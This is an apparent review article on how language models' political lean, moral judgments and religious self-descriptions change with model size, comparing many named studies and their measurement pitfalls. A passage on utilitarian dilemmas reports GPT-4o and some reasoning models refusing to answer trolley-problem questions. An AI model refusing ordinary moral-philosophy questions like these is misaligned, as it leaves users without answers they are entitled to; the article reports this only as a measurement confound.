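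The study's best evidence that the lean grows with size comes from the two Llama families, where the larger model scored 7 to 12 points further left in both languages. Reversing roughly two to four answers would produce a gap that size, and the study reports no repeated runs to show how much a model's answers vary by chance. However, the larger model was further left in all four comparisons. Neither Llama 3 model gave any neutral answers in English, so such answers can't explain the gap between them in that language.

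An earlier Wahl-O-Mat study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), found that larger models take clearer positions. Llama 2 7B stayed neutral in English, while Llama 3 70B aligned strongly with left-wing parties. The Wahl-O-Mat score does not distinguish between taking a clearer position and taking a more left-wing one.

### Two families in several sizes

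Debevc and colleagues designed their study to separate them. They tested the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3, at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, and of Alibaba's Qwen 3, at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. They gave each model the Political Compass test in 300 configurations, which varied the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the labels and order of the answers, and other details. They read the probability of each of the four answers directly from the model, so the results contain no noise from random sampling.

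The Political Compass website does not publish its scoring rules. To reconstruct them, the researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers and recorded the coordinates. They fitted a formula to 322 of these and checked it on the other 50, where its typical error was about 0.003 points. According to the formula, 18 propositions affect only the economic axis, 43 affect only the social axis and one affects neither, so each economic proposition counts for more. Changing the answer to an economic proposition from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47.

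Each configuration used one of four arrangements: normal, answers in reverse order, answer codes reversed, or both reversed. Averaging over the four removes a large source of error. A model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees with everything in the normal arrangement, which puts it at 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 points into the authoritarian half of the social axis. With the answers reversed, it strongly agrees with everything and scores equally far into the other half, so the two errors cancel out.

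To distinguish moderate views from answers that ignore the propositions, the researchers also checked whether the model's most probable answer to each proposition moved the score towards the libertarian-left quadrant. They call the share of answers that do so directional agreement. Two of the four possible answers to each proposition move the score in each direction, so the chance level is 0.50. The social axis needed a correction because agreeing moves the score one way for 31 of its propositions and the other way for only 12, so a model that agreed with everything could have reached 0.72. Calculating the share separately for the two groups and averaging the results brings the chance level back to 0.50.

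On economic propositions, directional agreement rose with every step in size, from 0.50 to 0.71 in Gemma 3 and from 0.55 to 0.67 in Qwen 3. It rose similarly on social propositions, from 0.50 to 0.70 in Gemma and from 0.55 to 0.69 in Qwen. The smallest Gemma stayed at about 0.50 under every condition, even when the researchers told it to play a political character, so its position near the centre of the compass is not evidence of moderate views. Even the largest Gemma gave right-wing answers to almost three in ten economic propositions.

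### How a constant lean can appear to grow

Answers that ignore what the propositions say pull a model's score towards the centre, so a model that gives fewer of them can seem to lean further even if its lean is the same. If a model would score L by answering every proposition based on what it says, but does so for only a share q of them, spread evenly over the test, its expected score is qL.

Directional agreement works the same way. If a share D of the content-driven answers points left, and half of the others do so by chance, the expected value is

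q × D + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q × (D − 0.5).

If D stays at 0.75, directional agreement rises from 0.55 when q is 0.2 to about 0.73 when q is 0.9. These figures are close to the economic results for the smallest Qwen and the largest Gemma. The whole rise that Debevc and colleagues measured could therefore occur without any change in the models' lean. The Wahl-O-Mat has the same weakness. A model that answers yes, neutral or no at random has an expected alignment of 50 per cent with any party that takes a side on every statement, which gives a θ of zero.

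There is independent evidence that q rises with size. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. They wrote paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each statement, and also swapped the order of the answer options. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and three other models. A model that responds to content should keep its answer when a statement is paraphrased and reverse it when the statement is negated.

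The largest Llama 2 model answered a statement and its paraphrase more consistently than the smallest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between the two answers and 0 is chance, Llama 2 7B scored 0.52, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 and people scored 0.90. Negation was much harder. A score of −1 would mean that the answer always reversed when the statement was negated, and people scored −0.69, Llama 2 70B −0.36 and Llama 2 7B −0.11. Even the 70B model often agreed with both a statement and its negation, or rejected both.

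### Larger models are easier to steer

Larger models are also better at answering as someone else, which suggests that they make more use of the content of the propositions and instructions. Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political personas. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. The two persona scores are nearly three quarters of the scale apart. Gemma 3 1B's scores hardly changed. Long descriptions of a persona's principles shifted the larger models' scores more than a short label did, but this was not true of models below 8B parameters.

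Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven chat models 200,000 short character descriptions, such as a historian from Ankara or an athletics coach from Sri Lanka, and had them take the Political Compass test as each character. Most answers stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. But the characters covered 14 to 35 per cent of the compass when played by models with 7B or 8B parameters, and 37 to 49 per cent when played by models with 70B or more.

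When the researchers added the words "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions, all seven models moved in that direction. Llama 3.1 8B moved 3.7 points on the social axis, and the 70B version moved 7.2. Qwen 2.5 7B moved 1.4 points, and the 72B version moved 6.9. The effect did not increase with size in every comparison, and the researchers warn that seven models are too few to establish a general law.

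Personas do not steer models equally well in every direction. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, an authoritarian-left persona raised the share of left-wing economic answers to 0.89 in the largest Gemma model, Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.53 of its social answers were authoritarian. The other seven models were at or below chance on the social axis. The models almost never refused to answer. In its role as an authoritarian socialist, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. With a right-wing persona, 0.81 of its social answers were authoritarian. The model may have learned to associate left-wing economics with permissive social views, or the Political Compass may be a poor measure of left-wing authoritarianism.

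Telling Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist also had a limited effect. The instruction made it choose "agree" and "disagree" far more often than "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", but 64 per cent of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71 per cent by default. A large model told to be moderate may therefore express the same positions more mildly.

### Does better answering explain the whole trend?

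The persona results give a rough check on whether the default lean grows by more than q does. By the formula above, a model's directional agreement exceeds chance by q × (D − 0.5). The same formula applies under a libertarian-left persona, with a higher D. If q is the same in both conditions, dividing the default excess by the persona excess cancels q. If the default lean itself strengthens with model size, this ratio should rise.

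The ratio follows from the figures Debevc and colleagues published, though they do not calculate it themselves. For Gemma 3 27B on economic propositions, it is (0.71 − 0.50) / (0.84 − 0.50), or 0.62.

| Model | Economic, default | Economic, persona | Economic ratio | Social, default | Social, persona | Social ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
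| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

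On the economic axis, the ratio is highest in the smaller models and does not rise steadily with size in either family. On the social axis, it fluctuates in Gemma and rises slightly in Qwen. This is roughly consistent with larger models mainly expressing a similar lean more reliably.

The calculation has serious limits. The small models' figures are so close to chance that rounding alone could put the economic ratio of Gemma 3 4B anywhere between 0.73 and 1. The calculation also assumes that models of every size understand the persona equally well, which is doubtful. When Bernardelle and colleagues added "left-libertarian" to their descriptions, three of the four models with 7B or 8B parameters moved right on economics, Qwen 2.5 7B by as much as 2.8 points, while all the models with 70B or more moved left. Those three may have moved right because "libertarian" often refers to free-market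 views in American English. If large models follow the persona better for reasons unrelated to q, the ratio will fall with size and could hide real growth in the default lean.

Dividing by the average excess across all four political personas, instead of the libertarian-left excess alone, makes the calculation less dependent on the libertarian-left label. The economic ratio still does not rise steadily with model size.

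The comparison between Gemma 3 12B and 27B is least affected by these problems, because both models follow the persona well. The default economic excess almost doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21, while the persona excess grows by only about a fifth. The larger model therefore seems to have a stronger default lean on economics. But Qwen 3 has no such jump between 14B and 32B, so the difference may be specific to those two Gemma models. The measurement effect probably explains much of the rise from the smallest models to the middle of each family, but it doesn't show how the lean changes with size among models that already answer consistently.

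Qwen 3 can also answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning, so the two modes can be compared at the same model size. With reasoning, its economic scores moved left by an average of 0.33 points, while its social scores showed no consistent change. Each mode ran with the developer's recommended settings, which differ in how randomly the model picks its words and how much it may write, so the settings rather than the reasoning may have caused the small shift.

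### Other questionnaires

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, report one of the clearest trends with size. They gave the Political Compass test in 14 languages to two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 3 and two of Aya Expanse, a family of multilingual models. In each family, the larger models scored further towards the libertarian left. Aya Expanse 8B's scores were scattered around the centre, in different quadrants depending on the language, while the 32B model's scores clustered tightly on the libertarian left in nearly all languages.

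This pattern was inconsistent in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian. For example, Llama 3.1 70B stayed close to the centre in Turkish and Slovenian. The variation between languages suggests that size alone does not determine the lean. If size affects the lean partly by making models better at answering, the trend could be weaker in languages that a model handles less well, but translation and differences in the training text could have the same effect.

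The researchers asked each question with 11 different opening phrases but always listed the answers in the same order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If a small model tended to choose the first option, it would look authoritarian, and a larger model without that tendency would look more libertarian by comparison. All the models gave a fair mix of agreement and disagreement, so this tendency cannot fully explain the results. But the models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, and only a test with the order reversed could show how much the tendency contributed.

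To deal with unsteady answers, Ceron and colleagues discarded every statement on which a model failed any of their tests. On the remaining statements, all the models still agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. The gap was widest for Llama 2 70B and narrowest for Llama 2 7B. However, the small models passed the tests on so few statements that they could not establish these models' positions in most policy areas. They conclude that a left-wing lean can be reliably claimed only for models with at least 20B parameters. Only two of their models are in that class, and one is GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published.

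Their results also show that the larger models' lean varied by subject. These models favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also supported law-and-order policies, which right-wing parties usually promote. They took no consistent position on migration. A larger model can therefore become more firmly left-wing on some subjects and more firmly right-wing on others, and its overall score then depends on how many questions the test asks about each subject.

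Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found no significant effect of model size on political lean. They asked 43 models American survey questions about immigration, abortion, the presidential election and the competence of the two parties, ten times each. They classified every answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. A model's directional score is the number of pro-Democratic answers minus the number of pro-Republican ones, divided by the total.

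The final score is the directional score multiplied by a consistency factor, 1 − H / log₂ 3, where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the three categories. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers are Democratic, 20 per cent Republican and 10 per cent neutral. The directional score is 0.5. The entropy is 1.16 out of a possible 1.58, so the consistency factor is 0.27 and the final score is about 0.14. A model that always gave Democratic answers would score 1.

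This score penalises inconsistency, so if larger models answer more consistently, the score should exaggerate any trend with size. But the researchers found no significant relationship between score and size among the models with published sizes, which ranged from 2B to 176B parameters. Gemma 2 27B, the largest of its family in the study, had the most Republican-leaning score, −0.39. InternLM 2.5 20B, from the Shanghai AI Lab, had the maximum Democratic score of 1.

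This weakens the claim that size is a good predictor of lean, but it does not show that size has no effect. At most 30 of the models had a published size, and they came from many families with different training. The analysis sorted them into three broad groups before looking for a relationship, which discards information. Differences between families could easily hide a moderate trend within each family. The models answered only 66 per cent of the questions on average. Faulborn and colleagues, who used items from the World Values Survey, also saw little effect of size among open chat models, but they tested few sizes per family.

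### Tasks other than questionnaires

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models judged how positive or negative a sentence is towards a named politician. The larger Llama 3 and Qwen models showed stronger biases than the smaller ones, and their biases were more similar across languages. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3 70B showed a negative bias towards far-right politicians that the 8B version did not. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that larger models are more biased in how they treat named politicians, countries and companies. That result concerns only the strength of the bias, so it is compatible with larger models leaning more strongly in whichever direction they already lean. Among reward models, larger ones lean further left than smaller ones.

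Tests on news summaries gave different results. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which models summarised equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, presented in random order. A model without a slant should produce about a third of its summaries in each category. The smallest Gemma 3 model was fairly balanced, and the larger ones shifted to the right. Qwen 2.5 models between 1.5B and 7B produced 44 to 54 per cent left-leaning summaries, while the largest moved towards the centre-right. Llama 3 leaned right at every size, with 50 to 56 per cent of its summaries leaning right.

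The Gemma result is surprising because larger models of the same family scored further left on the Political Compass. A questionnaire requires the model to take a position, while a summary depends on which parts of other people's articles the model keeps. Labelling errors may also have affected the result. Only 4 to 22 per cent of each model's summaries were labelled centre-leaning, so the labels may not identify balanced text well. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to generalise from a questionnaire to everything a larger model writes.

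### Base models

Nearly all of these studies tested chat models, so they cannot separate the effects of training text from those of post-training. Testing base models of several sizes would help, but questionnaires are poorly suited to them. Ceron and colleagues excluded the base models they tried because these gave no reliable answers. The base models that Faulborn and colleagues tested scored near zero with wide uncertainty. Under the qL formula, a base model would score near zero if its answers mostly didn't depend on the questions, whatever lean it had absorbed from its training text.

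*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports noticeable differences in political lean between model sizes within ALBERT and BART, two early language model families with well under 1B parameters per model. The researchers suggest that larger models pick up subtler biases in their training text. If so, the direction of any trend would depend on the text, and the finding does not show that larger base models generally move left.

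A more informative test would use base models trained on the same text, such as the Pythia models, and measure how they continue political passages instead of asking for their opinions. It would also need to check whether the larger models' continuations depend more on the passage's content. Otherwise, as with the questionnaires, a stronger response to the text could be mistaken for a stronger lean.

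## Moral judgments in small and large models

Studies of moral judgment usually measure how far a model's answers are from the average person's, rather than whether they lean left or right. Larger models tend to give answers closer to the average on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. But on questions about loyalty, authority and sanctity, the answers of more capable recent models tend to be further from the average, in the direction of American liberals' answers. Larger and newer models also give firmer answers.

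### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups a car should hit when it cannot stop in time. It collected 40 million choices from people in 233 countries and territories. The groups differ in age, sex, fitness, social status, number and species (humans or pets). They also differ in whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car would have to swerve to spare them.

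Researchers put thousands of these dilemmas to a model and work out how much each factor affects its choices. If a model spares the younger group in 70 per cent of the dilemmas that set young against old, and the older group in 30 per cent, its score for age is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A score of zero means age makes no difference, and a negative score means the model favours the old.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared 52 models with people. The human scores are about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.6 to 0.7 for sparing the larger group, 0.5 for the young, 0.4 for people crossing legally, 0.3 for people of high status, 0.2 for the fit, and 0.1 each for women and for pedestrians. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. A model that chose at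 random would score zero on every factor, and these human figures put it at a distance of between 1.1 and 1.2.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations, each a particular version of a model with extended reasoning on or off, ranging from 0.27B to 1000B parameters. Distance from the human average fell roughly as model size to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times the parameters is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50).

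In the simplest version of Takemoto's fit, a typical 1B model has a distance of about 1.4, a 10B model 1.1, a 100B model 0.9 and a 1000B model 0.7. A typical 1B model is therefore further from people than a random chooser would be, so random answers alone cannot explain its distance. Some small models have definite preferences that most people do not share. In the 2025 study, for example, the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 tended to spare the smaller group, and their distance was about 2. So part of the improvement with size is a real change in which group the models choose.

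Even the closest models differ from the average person. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found in a first test of four models that their choices were more uncompromising than people's. GPT-4 later scored above 0.9 both for saving humans over pets and for saving the larger group. The smallest distance from human preferences that bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured was 0.6, for a version of GPT-4. A model whose preferences all had the same direction as people's but were one and a half times as strong would be almost that far away.

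Factors other than size also matter. Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.8, close to that of the 70B models, but its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had a distance of 1.6. The update doubled the distance without changing the size, whereas under the power law a doubling would take a thousandfold change in size. Takemoto still found an effect of size across the 75 configurations after allowing for model family and release date. Release date made no detectable difference, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models were third-party estimates, and most developers do not disclose their training data.

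### Reasoning helps small models more

Configurations with extended reasoning were closer to people than other models of the same size, but the advantage shrank as size increased. In Takemoto's full model, reasoning changes the base-10 logarithm of the distance by −0.156 + 0.057 × log₁₀ S, where S is the size in billions of parameters. Reasoning therefore reduces the distance by 30 per cent for a 1B model, 20 per cent for a 10B model and 9 per cent for a 100B model. At 1000B the formula gives a slight increase, too small to distinguish from no effect.

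Because of the same interaction, size matters less among reasoning models. A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by 24 per cent without reasoning and by about 14 per cent with it. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of the ability that written reasoning adds. If so, this is some evidence for the capability explanation, because two different ways of making a model better at reasoning move its answers in the same direction. However, developers give reasoning models additional training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

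### Moral foundations in early models

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, explains moral disagreement by differences in how much weight people give to a few basic concerns. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes care as sensitivity to suffering, and sanctity (or purity) as ideals of cleanliness and self-control that draw on disgust. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weight all five more equally. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures these weights with 30 questions. People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a concern is to right and wrong, or how much they agree with a moral statement.

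The first language models given the questionnaire looked conservative. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's 62B model PaLM, asking each question 50 times. They measured how near each model was to nine human groups by adding up the differences between its five scores and each group's averages. The groups were the liberals, moderates and conservatives among internet volunteers, American students and Korean students. Four of the five models were nearest to a conservative group. The exception, DaVinci3, was nearest to moderate Korean students. It was the only one of the four GPT-3 versions that OpenAI was thought to have trained on human feedback.

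DaVinci2, the largest of the GPT-3 models not trained on feedback, was much closer to conservative volunteers (a distance of 1.2) than the smaller Curie (4.8) and Babbage (3.2) were. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that larger models may capture human values better, and that training on feedback then moves them away from people. Their figures support the second suggestion only for some groups. DaVinci3, which was trained on feedback, was further from moderate and conservative volunteers than DaVinci2 was, but closer to five of the six student groups.

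Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested DaVinci3 again, under the name GPT-3.5, in more than 1,000 runs. The model almost always chose the last political label on the list, picking "strongly conservative" in 99.6 per cent of runs when that label came last and "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent when that one did. With either order, its answers about moral foundations were still closer to those of human conservatives than to those of liberals.

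The questionnaire may explain part of this result. Conservatives weight the five foundations more evenly than liberals do, so a model that ignores the content of the questions and gives them all the same answer can look conservative. For example, if liberals average 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 on the foundations and conservatives average 3 on each, a model that always answers 3 is a total of 6 points from the liberals and 0 from the conservatives. On the Political Compass, answers that ignore the content make a model look moderate instead. DaVinci2 did weight the foundations fairly evenly, though it put fairness and care first and authority last.

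### Moral foundations in recent models

Later models favour some moral foundations over others. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each foundation, including liberty. When GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models had to choose one action, they all chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. The researchers compare this pattern to the morality common in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

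The models' preferences changed with the format of the question. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option from a list of six actions, but accepted it comparatively often when asked only whether to take that action. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority option from the list, but rejected it when it was presented alone. A choice from a list shows only which concern a model ranks first, so the model may still accept the concerns it did not choose. The dilemmas may also favour care and fairness, because the researchers struggled to make all six actions equally compelling and had more trouble with sanctity than with care.

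Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a different test with a better human comparison, because a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the test's 116 short scenes. Most scenes show someone violating a single moral foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play (care) or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4.

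Kirgis tested 21 models from six developers. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis also reports that almost every developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller and earlier ones, with a shift towards care, fairness and liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed a separate cluster, far from the average.

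This trend is less precise than Takemoto's because Kirgis reads it from a plot that compresses the models' answers into two dimensions, and does not estimate how much the distance grows. Most of the models have no published size, and the more capable ones are usually newer. Two of the largest models with known sizes, Llama 3.1 405B and the 671B DeepSeek-V3, come from developers whose models stayed relatively close to the American average. The result is therefore better evidence of how certain developers' models changed across generations than of the effect of size.

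Kirgis suggests one explanation for the loyalty gap that has little to do with politics. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, as when someone covers for a colleague, and developers train their assistants to be honest.

### How the distance can shrink on one test and grow on another

The Moral Machine has no questions about family loyalty, obedience to parents or purity, so a model's views on these can't add to the measured distance between its answers and people's. The test's strongest factors are ones on which most people agree, such as saving more lives and saving humans before pets. A small model that gets these wrong can end up far from people's answers.

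In the Moral Machine, a larger model can also be further from people than a smaller one on one factor, even though its total distance is lower. Suppose a small model scores 0.1 for humans over pets and zero for fitness, against human scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Its distance on these two factors is 0.54. If a larger model scores 0.6 and −0.2, its distance is 0.40, although it has reversed the human preference for sparing the fit. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Gemini models did slightly or moderately favour the less fit, and three Claude models favoured people of low status as well. bin Ahmad and Takemoto see this as a tendency to protect groups that might be vulnerable. It resembles the emphasis on care and fairness that Kirgis found, but it has little effect on the total distance because human preferences about fitness and status are weak.

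The two studies also cover different ranges of models. Takemoto's smallest model has 0.27B parameters, and much of the fall in distance occurs before 100B. Kirgis tested mostly commercial assistants, which probably no longer misjudged simple dilemmas. Models could approach the average person as they learn to handle these dilemmas, then move past that average as developers refine them. The OpenAI models in the 2025 Moral Machine study fit this account, since most of the GPT-4o and o1 models (0.9 to 1.0) were further from people than GPT-4 (0.6 to 0.8). But Claude Sonnet moved closer to people between versions 3 and 3.5, from 1.2 to 0.9. Running both tests on the same series of models would check this account directly, but nobody has done so yet.

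Finally, the two human averages come from different groups of people. The Moral Machine figures come from volunteers who visited a website, most of them in Western countries, while Kirgis's baseline represents American adults. If the volunteers were more liberal than the American public, a model that became more liberal would move closer to the Moral Machine average and further from Kirgis's baseline.

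### Utilitarian answers

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale splits this into two parts. Impartial beneficence is the willingness to help strangers as much as those close to us, even when this requires personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reproduces one of the items, which concerns torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and someone can score high on one part and low on the other.

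Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, using six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the options reversed. Compared with ordinary people, most models rejected instrumental harm more strongly and endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly, a combination that matches no standard moral theory. Small models endorsed impartial beneficence very strongly, while larger models' scores were closer to those of ordinary people. The table gives the scores for four pairs of models.

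| Smaller and larger model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 5.49 and 4.01 | 2.69* and 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B | 5.58 and 4.21 | 3.22 and 2.11 |
| Yi 6B and 34B | 5.37 and 4.63 | 3.72 and 2.80* |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Opus | 4.43 and 3.13 | 2.12 and 2.97 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

(An asterisk marks answers that varied too much for the researchers to treat them as a steady preference.)

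The larger Llama, Mistral and Yi models are further from the human average than the smaller ones on instrumental harm, but closer to it on the other half of the scale.

A simpler explanation for both changes in these families may be that larger models are less inclined to agree with whatever they read. Agreement counts as utilitarian on every statement, so a weaker tendency to agree would lower the scores on both halves. Both scores also fall by about a point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reversing the order of the options doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model can agree too readily wherever the word "agree" appears. Reversed statements, like those that Faulborn and colleagues wrote for political questions, would show how much of the trend is due to this tendency. The explanation doesn't fit the Claude pair, since Opus is less beneficent than Haiku but more willing to accept harm.

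Some researchers have also claimed that better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, saving the five means pushing someone in front of it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and many wordings. GPT-4o's low score on the trolley problem reflected refusals triggered by the question "Should I...?", not a moral principle. When asked whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, all four models gave the utilitarian answer. On the footbridge, the reasoning models did tend to be more utilitarian, but they often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian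 answer. The evidence for a general shift is therefore weak.

### Firmer answers

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how decisive models are. They gave 22 models difficult dilemmas, each a choice between an action that breaks a moral rule and one that follows it. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, with varied wording and the two actions in both orders. The researchers counted a dilemma as a near-tie if the model chose the rule-breaking action between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

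On a core set of 108 dilemmas, models with fewer than 10B parameters had near-ties in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for models with more than 100B. The larger models were therefore more decisive, but they chose the rule-breaking action about as often overall as the smaller ones (43 and 45 per cent). This comparison is suggestive at best, because only two models had a published size above 100B, and both were versions of DeepSeek-V3. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger and newer versions also gave more decisive answers.

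Newer models from most developers were also more likely to follow the rule. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the rule-breaking action in roughly three cases out of ten. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people chose it in 57 per cent of their answers. Recent commercial models can therefore give an answer with high confidence that most of these respondents would reject.

The survey also found that people split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, while the GPT and Claude 4.5 models had such divided answers on at most 4. Each respondent answered a dilemma only once, so the human figure measures disagreement between people and cannot show whether the models are more certain than an individual person. But the comparison shows that repeated runs of one model reproduce little of the range of human opinion. Park and colleagues had found an extreme case of this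 in GPT-3.5, which called the footbridge push impermissible in every run, while 11 to 17 per cent of people in two large samples allowed it.

Firmer answers can still change with the details of a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, to describe the victims' suffering, or to make the victims the reader's own family. Nearly all the models then chose to break the rule more often. Replacing strangers with people close to the reader raised the rule-breaking share by 3 percentage points in models under 10B and by 11 points in those above 100B, compared with 12 points among people. The shift in the largest models was the closest to the human one, although the human figure comes from only 20 dilemmas.

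Written reasoning may also make models more decisive. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a study of many variants of the trolley problem, reports that prompts asking for explicit reasoning often had this effect and also made models disagree more with one another. This is evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads every model to the same moral answers.

The reasons models give change much less with size. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) graded the explanations of 13 models on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages are based on punishment and self-interest, the middle ones on social expectations and law, and the highest two on abstract principles such as human rights. The highest two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent among people. Larger models scored slightly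 higher, but all the averages were between 5 and 6, and an 8B model (5.17) scored above a 32B one (5.00).

If such explanations showed moral development, small models should start at lower stages. Kasat and colleagues think the models instead learned a style of explanation in post-training. They note that some models justified their choices with high principles but chose actions more typical of lower stages. However, language models did the grading and may give that style higher scores.

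### Which people larger models resemble

Almost all of the human averages in these studies come from Western countries, so they cannot show whether larger models are closer to people in general. Europeans made up 86 per cent of Sauter and Schirmer's respondents. The reference group for the utilitarianism scale was 282 people, most of them university-educated, although a survey of more than 15,000 Latin Americans produced similar averages. Takemoto warns that the power law might be different if models were compared with the preferences of a particular culture.

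Within these limits, the evidence that larger models judge more like people is strongest for judgments that most people share, such as saving the larger group. Recent assistants have moved towards liberal moral foundations, but this shift follows developer and generation at least as closely as size. Kirgis measured distance only from the American average, so the models may have moved past American liberals too. Larger models' firmer answers don't show which way they lean, but they can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

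## Religious and secular views in model answers

A language model might be called secular if it describes itself as non-religious, gives secular answers to survey questions about God, leaves religion out of its advice, or favours unbelief when a user is choosing between a faith and none. Most current chat models give fairly secular survey answers and seldom bring up religion in everyday advice. But they tend to encourage an atheist who wants to join a religion more than a believer who wants to become an atheist.

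### How models describe their own religion

Most of what researchers know about models' religious self-descriptions comes from questionnaires. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to GPT-4 Turbo and a range of open models, most with about 7B parameters. One, from the Pew Research Center, has 16 questions and sorts Americans into seven groups, from the devout "Sunday Stalwarts" to the "Solidly Secular". Most models landed in the highly or somewhat religious groups, and only one was Solidly Secular. Llama 3 was a "God-and-Country Believer". The researchers had expected the models to be secular, because they assumed that most of the training text had little to do with religion. The other questionnaire has 133 statements and includes a scale from atheistic to religious, on which the models were generally religious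 or neutral.

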